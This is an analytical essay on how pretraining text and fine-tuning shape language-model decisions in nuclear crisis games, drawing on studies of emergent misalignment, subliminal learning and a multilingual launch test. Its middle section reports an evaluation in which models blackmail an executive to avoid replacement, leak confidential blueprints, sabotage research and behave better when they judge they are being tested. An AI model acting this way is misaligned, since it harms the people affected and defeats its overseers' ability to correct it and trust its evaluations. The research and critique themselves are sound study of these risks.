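Rewards can have a similar effect to examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found broad misalignment in a model that had learned reward hacking through reinforcement learning. According to Brazilek and Tidmarsh, the study also found that later fine-tuning repaired the model's behaviour only in contexts that resembled a chat. A crisis game with a menu of moves and an opponent who strikes back is not much like a chat, so a model could pass a safety test of ordinary questions and still behave badly in the game.

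Schreiber and Goldstein report that Taylor and colleagues (2025) produced broad misalignment even with training examples of reward hacking that had no harmful content, although the effect was weak or absent in two Qwen models.

The reason the training gives for an act does seem to matter. In the experiment by Betley and colleagues, training on insecure code caused emergent misalignment when the code was passed off as normal work, but not when it was written for a class. Inoculation prompting builds on this. The developer adds a line to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is following an instruction when it misbehaves and is less likely to become bad in general. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2025), this reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but some prompts could still bring much of the behaviour back.

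*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists further limits. Dickson (2025) found that, in open models, training on the educational version still left misalignment significantly above its original level. In other settings, inoculation prompting made two of six models more willing to comply with explicit requests for the behaviour the prompting was meant to prevent.

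If framing works the same way for strategy, a model rewarded for bluffing in a task clearly labelled as a board game might learn only how to play that game. The same rewards in an exercise about advising governments would be more likely to affect real advice. Someone trying to explain why a model escalated would then need to know how its training tasks were labelled as well as which moves earned rewards.

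### Traits passed on in lists of numbers

Developers can also fine-tune a model on text written by another model. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that this can pass on a trait even when the text is unrelated to that trait, and they called the effect subliminal learning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a typical set-up. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model that its favourite colour is emerald and have it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers, without seeing the instruction, becomes more likely to answer emerald when asked for its favourite colour. Related traits can also shift, sometimes by more than the teacher's original trait.

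This works only if teacher and student started from the same parameters. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the teacher's preference alters its choice of numbers in a way that depends on the accidental details of its parameters. A student that shares those details can pick up the preference by training on the numbers, but for any other model the alterations are noise. The paper uses the same idea to explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

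In very small models, much of the signal may lie in which numbers the teacher favours. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) counted how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences, then replaced every number with a random draw from those counts. The students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect.

A favourite colour is much simpler than a theory of deterrence, but a teacher model can pass on more complicated traits too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model trained on 100,000 number sequences picked up its teacher's tendency to hack a chess game. The student also received the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely pieces of text at each step, which provide far more information than the numbers alone.

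A hawkish model could therefore pass on its tendencies through training data about spreadsheets, and counting escalatory passages in that data would not reveal them. But this requires models that started from the same parameters, so it is unlikely to explain why Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, which come from three competing companies, all avoided concessions in Payne's tournament.

### Did training give GPT-5.2 a threshold?

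Fine-tuning can also hold a model back from escalating. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne suggests that RLHF had rewarded diplomatic language until the model valued de-escalation for its own sake. In his view, this kind of training sets a high threshold for escalation but does not prohibit it, and a deadline can push the model over that threshold.

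GPT-5.2's written reasoning offers some support. In one open-ended game, its stated objective was to recover territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment", although Payne's code doesn't specify an ultimate goal for the players. When it played against itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, even though one was slowly losing territory throughout. When it did use nuclear weapons under a deadline, it described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Its highest deliberate choice was a final warning, one rung below all-out strategic war.

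Stopping below the top rung, strategic war, is weak evidence, though, because Claude never chose it either and Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2's limits on targets were also not entirely consistent. Payne writes that GPT-5.2, unlike Gemini, never explicitly threatened civilians, but it won one deadline game by choosing the rung that threatens major cities.

There is also a simpler explanation for the change under deadlines. Suppose a model escalates when the loss it expects from holding back, $L$, is greater than some threshold $\tau$:

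$$L>\tau$$

Payne hypothesizes that RLHF raised the threshold $\tau$. But GPT-5.2 would have behaved the same way with an ordinary threshold if it had underestimated $L$ in the open-ended games. It predicted that its opponents would be milder than they were, and with no deadline, later recovery always seemed possible. On the last turn before a deadline, recovery is no longer possible, so $L$ rises sharply.

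Payne gives conflicting descriptions of this. He writes that GPT-5.2 precisely forecast its opponents' aggression and held back regardless, which would favour a high threshold, but he also reports that it chronically underestimated its opponents. His full results are online, so someone could check what GPT-5.2 did on the turns when it predicted a heavy attack. Restraint on those turns would support the first description. If it held back mostly when it expected the opponent to hold back too, optimism would be enough to explain its restraint.

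Even a high threshold might not come from RLHF. Payne acknowledges that he has no access to OpenAI's training details and that a different underlying model could be responsible. The scenarios with deadlines also had their own stories, so he can't be sure that time pressure overcame the restraint. If Claude and Gemini had similar training on human preferences, as most commercial assistants have, then RLHF by itself doesn't produce restraint, and the restraint must come from what OpenAI's raters or reward rules favoured.

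The same uncertainty arises with much simpler decisions. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), four leading models became more cautious as the stakes of a gamble rose, while two smaller open models did not. Claude Opus 5, for example, gave up about 5% of a gamble's expected value for certainty at the lowest stakes and about 15% at ten million dollars. The researchers suggest that the leading models may be copying human caution from their training text, or that fine-tuning may have taught them to be careful when consequences are large. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right.

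### Same web text, different models

Shared web text can't explain why Payne's three models behaved so differently. Fine-tuning might, but so might differences in how companies filter the web, which books they license and which synthetic documents they add.

Separating the two influences is easier in principle than it looks. Let $y_{ij}$ be how much a model escalates when it has pretraining $i$ and fine-tuning $j$:

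$$y_{ij}=\mu+b_i+f_j+g_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all models, $b_i$ is the effect of the pretraining, $f_j$ is the effect of the fine-tuning, and $g_{ij}$ covers cases where the same fine-tuning works differently on different models. In Payne's tournament, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models each combine a company's pretraining with that same company's fine-tuning. Because no model mixes companies, any split between $b$ and $f$ fits the results equally well.

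Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version keeps the pretraining fixed. Rivera and colleagues included such a pair, GPT-4-Base and GPT-4, in their simulation, but base models handle game instructions badly. Wang, Li and Chen provide a lower-pressure comparison, using a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance in which a higher score means more willingness to take risks. Their prompts were neutral, encouraged risk-taking or encouraged caution.

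| Model | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

Fine-tuning lowered the neutral scores only slightly. Its main effect was to make the models respond more strongly to the prompt. For Llama, the gap in scores between aggressive and cautious prompts grew from about 10 points to 27. So even when the pretraining is the same, fine-tuning can change a model's decisions by making it follow the prompt more closely, rather than by giving it a strategic leaning of its own. In the wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, by contrast, describing the advisers as pacifists or sociopaths changed little. This may be because telling a model to take risks is a clearer instruction than telling it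 that its colleagues are pacifists.

Dhoot and colleagues came close to the opposite comparison by applying the same character training to different models. The training took hold readily in Gemma but not in Qwen, although both could play the character when the description was in the prompt. The models had already been through their own developers' training, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus, but it does suggest that $g$ is not zero. A reward scheme that makes one company's model restrained might do little to another's, and there may be no single answer to how much of a model's behaviour comes from fine-tuning.

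The differences between models at least seem stable. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared six models on three tasks and found that five kept nearly the same order of caution from task to task. The perfect agreement the paper reports depends on excluding the sixth, Grok 4, after seeing that it didn't fit. This stability supports the idea that models have dispositions, but it doesn't show which stage of training produced them.

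### A model for a defence ministry

Schreiber and Goldstein introduce their study with a hypothetical defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse fewer requests and accidentally gets one that deceives its users. Their experiments used code and medical data, but such a ministry would still have reason to be careful. Its training examples would probably be questions from officers with answers from staff, and Li and colleagues found that the effects of fine-tuning spread more from advice than from code. The effects also spread more to questions close to the training data, and a crisis briefing would be very close. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that side effects were harder to separate from the intended skill when the training subject was nearer to the behaviour they were testing.

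Military training would not necessarily make a model escalate. The effect would depend on what the answers recommended, and staff officers often recommend caution. Running the same crisis simulation on the model before and after the training would test this.

Such a comparison would have to separate refusals from decisions not to strike. Suppose the original model refuses 60 of 100 nuclear scenarios and recommends a strike in 4 of the remaining 40. If the ministry trains it never to refuse and its preferences stay the same, it will recommend about 10 strikes in 100 scenarios. The number of strikes more than doubles, but the rate among scenarios the model answers is 10% both times. If the ministry reported only the total, the model would seem more hawkish, although the training had changed only how often it answers.

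## Blackmail under threat of replacement: a case traced to training text

A developer can investigate a model's training in ways that outsiders can't, because it has the base model, the fine-tuning data and the means to retrain. Anthropic did this in the best-documented attempt so far to trace a decision under pressure to its source in training. The decision was blackmail in a fictional office. Although the scenario didn't involve war, it included three of the four kinds of pressure that crisis simulations impose: a deadline, a threat to the model and something close to an instruction to win.

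### Alex at Summit Bridge

In a test from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, a model plays Alex, an AI agent that reads all the email at a company called Summit Bridge and can send messages without approval. Its instructions are to serve American interests. Alex learns from the emails that the company now wants a more global outlook, and that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at five o'clock that afternoon and install a system that shares this outlook. It also learns that Kyle, who is married, is having an affair.

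The researchers ruled out ethical alternatives to blackmail. The emails imply that employees have already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board can't be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agree with him. Nobody tells the model to blackmail anyone, but the researchers kept revising the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two Claude models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4. The results therefore show how often models blackmail in a scenario designed to elicit it. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

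Sixteen models played the scenario 100 times each. In a second version, the model had no assigned goal, and according to the emails, its replacement would have the same priorities. A third test kept the conflict over goals but guaranteed that the model would not be shut down. In this test, the model could leak a military contractor's confidential blueprints to a competitor that shared its goal. The table gives the percentage rates for nine of the models.

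| Model | Blackmail, goal conflict and threat | Blackmail, threat only | Leak, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

When the models faced neither a threat of replacement nor a goal conflict, none blackmailed Kyle, and only one run of the leaking test ended in a leak. So opportunity alone did not lead the models to blackmail. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

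### Does the model fight to survive?

The assumption here is that an AI facing shutdown fights to survive. Unlike the assumption that a concession invites the next demand, it describes how a certain kind of character behaves, not whether that behavior will work. If it comes from training text, it would most naturally influence the model's decision through the persona the model plays.

The table fits this assumption for only some models. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed Kyle when the threat was the only pressure, but it leaked the blueprints almost every time to serve its assigned goal. It seems to have taken an instruction too far, with no concern for its own survival. Claude Opus 4 fits the assumption better, since it blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs even when its replacement would carry on the same work. But in that version, some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others argued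 that losing them would harm the company or doubted that the new system had the same priorities. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether the talk of survival has any effect. They ran the blackmail scenario on four open models that write out their reasoning, and collected 20 transcripts per model that ended in blackmail. For each sentence, they let the model continue 100 times from the point just before it. A deleted idea often comes back in other words, so they also kept intervening until it stayed away. They then compared the outcomes with the idea present, $p$, and absent, $q$, using

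$$\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

where $a$ runs over six outcomes, from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown. The result is zero if the idea makes no difference. For sentences about self-preservation it was about 0.001 to 0.003, which by a standard inequality means that removing them changed the blackmail rate by no more than about four percentage points on average. Sentences that planned the threat had more influence.

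Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival mostly justify a choice the model would have made anyway. A transcript full of talk about survival is therefore poor evidence of a disposition to resist shutdown. The model could still have one, because a disposition can operate without the model mentioning it, and the prompt still announced the shutdown in every rerun. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated self-preservation in models up to mid-2025 as "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence rather than a probability. They judged that none of the studies provided strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use.

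### Three hypotheses about the cause

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) begins with three possible explanations for the blackmail by Claude 4 models. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally encouraged blackmail. Training in other skills might have generalized badly. Or the safety training might have had a gap, because it consisted mostly of chats in which Claude used no tools. A model acting as an agent might then have fallen back on what it learned in pretraining.

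They now think the third explanation is largely right, and that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it by predicting how an AI in such a story would behave. One supporting experiment changed only the AI's name in a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often under a randomly chosen name than under the name Claude, though the rate was still high under its own name. The safety training seems to be tied partly to the Claude character. A model playing the leader of an invented nuclear state is even further from that character than one playing Alex.

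The case against the first two explanations rests on further training, in which the researchers trained several versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning. Misbehaviour fell during the run, even in the baseline version, so they infer that their rewards weren't the source. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for general readers, describes a similar run focused on alignment data, in which the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

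This is reasonable evidence against the first explanation, but it is little evidence for or against the second, because the reinforcement learning covered only tasks meant to make the model harmless. If training on coding or other tasks had taught the model to pursue goals ruthlessly, leaving those tasks out would have hidden the effect.

A more helpful figure, in the appendix of the longer post, shows that a model with pretraining and some generic supervised fine-tuning, but no reinforcement learning of its own, already had a blackmail rate above 60%. So the model didn't need rewards to acquire the behaviour. A small caveat is that the fine-tuning transcripts came from a production reinforcement-learning run, so the model could in principle have picked up a habit from that run through subliminal learning.

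### What the new training did

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios resembling the tests. They generated thousands of these, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which it didn't use the unethical option. Its average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

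The researchers then generated new answers with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training. The model made the same choices as before, but its answers discussed the ethics of the situation more. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

In the most efficient training data, a human faces a difficult decision and asks Claude for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without approval. Claude suggests ways to speed up approvals but leaves the decision about the threshold to the people responsible. About 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests.

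| Added training | Tokens | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios like the tests, good choices | 30 million | Average of three | 22% | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | Average of three | 22% | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | Average of three | 22% | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | Average of three | 22% | about 1% |
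| Constitution documents, some stories | over 300 million | Blackmail | over 60% | 25% |
| Constitution documents, emphasis on stories | not given | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |

The 3% therefore belongs to the scenarios with ethical reasoning, and the advice did better. According to the post's introduction, the advice reduced misbehaviour to zero, but the detailed results imply about 1%, since the researchers report 19% without the last step in preparing the data and call this a nineteenfold difference. In that step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the advice hardly helped.

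The last two rows can't be ranked against the rows above. They start from a much higher rate because they measure blackmail alone, in models with only light fine-tuning. These models trained on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on fiction about well-behaved AIs. In an earlier experiment, training on about 14 million tokens of stories alone significantly reduced misbehaviour, although none of the stories was written about blackmail or anything like the tests. Later, adding about 12,000 stories to the constitution documents cut blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories depicted ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the AI kept its composure. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these features matter or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

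Models that began reinforcement learning with better behaviour still behaved better than the others at the end of the run. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats also helped a little, even though the tools were useless for the task. This fits the idea of a gap, because the original chats had no tools.

### Zero blackmail since Claude Haiku 4.5

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, meaning it never blackmailed anyone. But according to the longer post, Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and its predecessor Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, so Haiku 4.5's perfect score is partly a result of that training. Sonnet 4.5 came close to zero on blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the test-like scenarios. The perfect scores from Opus 4.5 onwards are better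 evidence of a general improvement.

These scores are still Anthropic's own, on its own test, though it released the test's code so that others can check the behaviour, if not the training. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, a study of prompts for ethical reasoning, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On their agentic misalignment tests, the rate of harmful actions was 0% in all 16 combinations they ran. This agrees with Anthropic's claim but makes it less informative. If OpenAI's and xAI's models now score zero too, a model can do so without Anthropic's stories or its constitution. The test also can't show which model is safer if they all score zero.

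Newer models may also recognize the scenario, which could greatly lower their blackmail rates. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or in real use, and ran this version 500 times. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. It called about two-thirds of the runs a test, so the overall rate must have been between 16% and 30%, depending on the runs in which it gave no verdict. Without that instruction, the rate was at least 86%. A model that considers unprompted whether it is being tested could score very well without being any safer in real use.

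This problem is less likely to affect the training experiments than the scores of recent production models. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the test, so the pretraining data couldn't have described it. Such a model might still infer from the suspiciously convenient emails that it is being tested. But in the transcript the researchers reproduce, a model trained on advice rejects blackmail because it would be manipulative and a breach of privacy, and doesn't mention a test.

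In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) acknowledged the progress on blackmail but found that newer models, including Claude models, took other unauthorized actions in new simulations.

### From the repair to the cause

It is tempting to conclude that because new text removed the blackmail, old text must have caused it. To see the problem, suppose that a model's tendency to blackmail is a sum:

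$$z=t+r+s+n$$

Here $t$ comes from the original pretraining text, $r$ from the original fine-tuning, $s$ from the scenario and $n$ from the new training. The repair made $n$ strongly negative, so $z$ fell. It would have fallen just as far if $t$ had been zero and $r$ large.

Training on stories about AIs helped, but so did training on advice to people and on descriptions of useless tools. If each successful repair identified a cause, the blackmail would have had three separate causes. The gap hypothesis explains these results better, because many kinds of training could fill a gap. But if that hypothesis is right, the success of the stories is not particular evidence that stories caused the blackmail.

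In one case, documents repaired a problem that began elsewhere. Brazilek and Tidmarsh recount that MacDiarmid and colleagues eliminated the broad misalignment that followed reward hacking by using documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad. That association may itself have come from pretraining text, which would make text a partial cause, but the misalignment didn't appear until the rewards had taught the model to cheat.

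The evidence that the blackmail comes from pretraining is therefore mainly its high rate before reinforcement learning, and the repairs add little. But pretraining text includes much more than stories about evil machines. A model could also learn from crime novels and court reports that people threatened with ruin use whatever secrets they have. Anthropic raises a third possibility, a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model uses the affair because in a story such a detail would be there for a reason. All three explanations trace the blackmail to training text, but only the one based on stories about evil machines involves an assumption about AI.

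Press coverage has tended to name only stories about evil AI as the cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as believing that the source was internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Kutasov and colleagues write only that science fiction is the most likely origin of the model's expectations, and they report no experiment that removed it. Their explanation also depends on the gap in safety training, which the headline omits. The article describes the repair as fiction about AIs in the same kind of situation, but the stories weren't about such situations, and the most efficient data had no AI in a dilemma at all. The article does say that the explanation may be incomplete. As with the crisis games, text that all the models presumably shared can't by itself explain why their blackmail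 rates ranged from 0% to 96%.

To show that these stories caused the blackmail, researchers would have to train a model from scratch without text in which AIs resist being shut down. They would also need three models for comparison: one trained without an equal amount of other fiction, one without accounts of people using secrets as leverage, and one on everything. All four would then get the same fine-tuning and take the same test. If blackmail fell only in the first model, that would be strong evidence that the assumption about AI was the cause. Tice and colleagues came closest to this experiment with their filtered corpus, but their filter removed favourable portrayals of AI along with hostile ones.

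Researchers outside Anthropic could run this experiment, because the training data of the OLMo 3 models are public. *TrustMI* (2026) has already tested two of these models in the blackmail scenario, along with Qwen and Llama models. Methods that trace an output to training documents could suggest which stories to remove first. The main practical difficulty may be finding a model that is small enough to train several times but capable enough to infer from Kyle's emails that blackmail is possible, since removing stories can't reduce blackmail in a model that never attempts it.

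## What changes when the model reasons in another language

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can ask it the same question in another language. The model's parameters and the facts of the scenario stay the same, but the model probably draws more on Japanese text when it answers in Japanese than when it answers in English. This makes language a natural experiment, in which researchers use an existing difference instead of creating one. If the decision changes, the cause may be a difference in what people have written about war in the two languages.

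Language can also change a decision for reasons unrelated to the pretraining corpus. A translator may alter a rule without noticing, a developer may have used different fine-tuning examples in each language, and a model may understand some languages less well than others.

### Launching when nobody can retaliate

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested this by giving nine models a nuclear decision. The model advises a country called Alpha, which is competing with Beta for a resource called oranium. Each round, both sides choose a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, so the model chooses only the tenth and final move. Alpha has already armed its nuclear weapons and Beta has none, so a launch destroys Beta and wins the game with no risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that Alpha's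 leadership expects a win and didn't mention civilians or ethics. The task was presented as an academic board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use.

Alpha starts the last round in one of three positions. When it is losing, with 10% of the oranium to Beta's 55%, it can win only by launching. When the sides are level at 30% each, launching guarantees a win, while conventional force might not. When Alpha is winning by 55% to 10%, it will win without launching. Each model faced each position 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Brazilian Portuguese. The table shows the launch rates, in percent, for the four models whose decisions varied most with language.

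| Model | Position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Losing | 97 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| | Level | 93 | 17 | 90 | 97 |
| | Winning | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Losing | 90 | 43 | 57 | 57 |
| | Level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| | Winning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Losing | 10 | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| | Level | 33 | 0 | 7 | 20 |
| | Winning | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
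| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Losing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Level | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Winning | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |

Sonnet changed the most. In Japanese, it never launched when it was winning and seldom did when the sides were level. Across the level and winning positions, the three Claude models launched 52 times in 180 English runs and 5 times in 180 Japanese ones. Sonnet made 40 of the 52 English launches. Opus didn't launch in either position in English, so its rate could not fall.

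Touchent concludes that the taboo on nuclear use seems absent in English but present in Japanese. Opus's English results don't fit that description, nor do the French and Portuguese results. Opus launched in 30% of level games in Portuguese but in none in English. When Gemini Pro was winning, its launch rate rose from 53% in English to 100% in both French and Portuguese. If English text simply made models more hawkish, launches should be less frequent in every other language.

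The other five models launched in most runs whatever the language. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 did so 83% to 100% of the time in every position, and Gemini Flash 3 did so 68% to 100% of the time. Touchent argues that language can only influence a model that already hesitates in English. But a model near 100% could be under the same influence without showing it. Suppose the launch rate depends on an underlying inclination $z$ through

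$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Sonnet's fall from 93% to 17% in level games is then a drop in $z$ of about 4.2. The same drop would lower a true rate of 99.9% only to 93%, which matches GPT-5.2's Japanese result in level games. Thirty runs are too few to distinguish a true rate of 99.9% from one of 95%, so these models may or may not have become more cautious in Japanese.

That argument doesn't work for Gemini Flash. When it was winning, it launched 79% of the time in English, which left plenty of room for a drop, but it launched slightly more often in Japanese (85%). The effect of Japanese on Sonnet therefore doesn't extend to every model that doesn't always launch.

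### The language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning

A Japanese prompt usually leads to Japanese reasoning, so the main experiment couldn't separate the two. Touchent therefore gave Sonnet the winning position again, in English or Japanese, and added an instruction to do all its analysis in one language or the other. The launch rates were:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
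|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

The top row is the best evidence that translation did not cause the effect. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts and might have made the Japanese version sound graver, but both conditions in the top row use the same English prompt and differ only in the language named in the instruction.

Touchent concludes that the reasoning language drives the effect and the prompt language doesn't. The first claim is well supported, but the second is too strong. With Japanese reasoning, changing the prompt from English to Japanese cut launches from 37% to 7% (11 runs to 2), and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

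Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, offer a way to compare the two influences. If $Y(a,b)$ is the result with prompt language $a$ and reasoning language $b$, the effect of the reasoning language is the average change when only $b$ varies:

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}}=\tfrac12\Big(|Y(\text{en},\text{ja})-Y(\text{en},\text{en})|+|Y(\text{ja},\text{ja})-Y(\text{ja},\text{en})|\Big)$$

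The effect of the prompt language is calculated the same way, except that $a$ varies instead. For Sonnet, the effect is about 65 points for the reasoning language and about 22 for the prompt language.

Li, Kang and De Bie developed the method for everyday moral dilemmas in English and Chinese, such as whether wealthy parents may demand a paternity test before they support their son's pregnant girlfriend. Across nine models, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of harsh verdicts by 7.2 percentage points, while changing the story language shifted it by 3.5. The ratio was similar when they repeated the test with Google's translations. The reasoning language therefore mattered more than the story language in these dilemmas, as it did in nuclear games, but its effect was far smaller than the one Touchent found.

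Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when an English prompt told it to reason in English, but in only 40% when the same prompt lacked that instruction. Telling it to reason in English therefore raised the launch rate by 53 points. When the English prompt told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%, about the same as with no instruction. Touchent suggests that the instruction forces deliberate analysis, which in English means calculating how to win. A prompt that demanded careful analysis without naming a language would have tested this, but Touchent reports no such condition.

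How the reasoning affected the choice is also uncertain. The prompt's answer format puts the action before the reasoning, so a model that follows this order picks a number before writing its explanation. It may have reasoned privately beforehand, but Touchent could observe only the visible text and acknowledges that any hidden reasoning may have been in another language. The instruction could also affect the choice without any reasoning. If someone asks for an analysis in Japanese, the adviser and the readers are presumably Japanese, and a model could play a Japanese adviser using what it learned about Japan from English books.

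### Does writing about Hiroshima explain the restraint?

Touchent's explanation is that Japanese writing presents nuclear weapons mainly as a source of human suffering. The prefix *hibaku*, roughly "exposed to the bomb", is added to ordinary nouns to name pianos, streetcars, buildings and trees that survived the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Five terms connected with the bombings have articles in Japanese Wikipedia but not in English Wikipedia. Films and comics such as *Barefoot Gen* and *Godzilla* have spread the same associations. If a model draws on this vocabulary only when it reasons in Japanese, that would explain why the reasoning language matters so much.

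Sonnet's explanations partly fit this. When it was winning, 80% of its Japanese answers used moral vocabulary that wasn't in the prompt, compared with 43% of its English ones. In one Japanese answer, it declined to launch because it saw no reason to incur the "moral cost". When Opus was losing, it sometimes wrote in Japanese that it accepted defeat. These answers also show that the models understood the game, so misreading the Japanese rules doesn't explain their restraint.

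Moral vocabulary was also associated with restraint in English. Of the 13 English runs that contained it, one ended in a launch, compared with 11 of the 17 without it. But Touchent compiled the word list after reading the answers, and it includes words such as "excessive" and "disproportionate". A model that has just decided not to launch is very likely to describe a launch in those words, so the association doesn't show that moral thinking caused the decision.

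The evidence about the corpus is much weaker. Touchent couldn't inspect the models' training data, so used Wikipedia instead. Its article titles show that the vocabulary exists, but not how common it is in training text or whether it affects a decision about oranium. The Japanese name for Hiroshima appeared once in 8,646 reasoning traces (which must include runs beyond the two experiments described here), and *hibaku* words didn't appear at all. Touchent takes this to mean that the models absorbed a moral tone without recalling the history. That is possible, but frequent references to Hiroshima would surely have counted in favour of the corpus explanation too, so the traces do little to test it.

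French is a better test because it has no comparable vocabulary and France has its own nuclear weapons. Sonnet still never launched in French when it was winning, and it usually called the destruction gratuitous. So switching from English was enough to stop Sonnet from launching when it had nothing to gain. In level games, however, it launched 90% of the time in French and only 17% in Japanese. That gap suggests that Japanese has an additional effect, and Japanese writing about the bombings is a plausible cause.

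Other models' behavior makes Japanese training text a less convincing explanation for Sonnet's restraint. Gemini Pro also held back in Japanese, but it reasoned that a launch was strategically unnecessary and didn't mention victims or morality. GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 have presumably trained on Japanese Wikipedia too, but they launched almost every time, so Japanese text can't be the whole explanation.

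Even if the explanation is right, it concerns a moral attitude more than a strategic assumption. The assumptions in dispute are about how an adversary will react to a concession or a limited strike. Beta can't react to anything, because the game ends when Alpha launches. The model's restraint also wasn't conciliatory. In every answer without a launch that Touchent reproduces, it chose level 8, full-scale conventional war.

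### State media and answers about governments

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) goes further in connecting a language effect to particular training text. The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for official news and political education. They then searched nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long overlaps in wording with these articles.

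About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of this wording had spread elsewhere on the web before it entered the dataset.

Waight and colleagues then tested whether commercial models had memorized phrases typical of state-coordinated media. Given the first ten words of each of 1,000 such phrases, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

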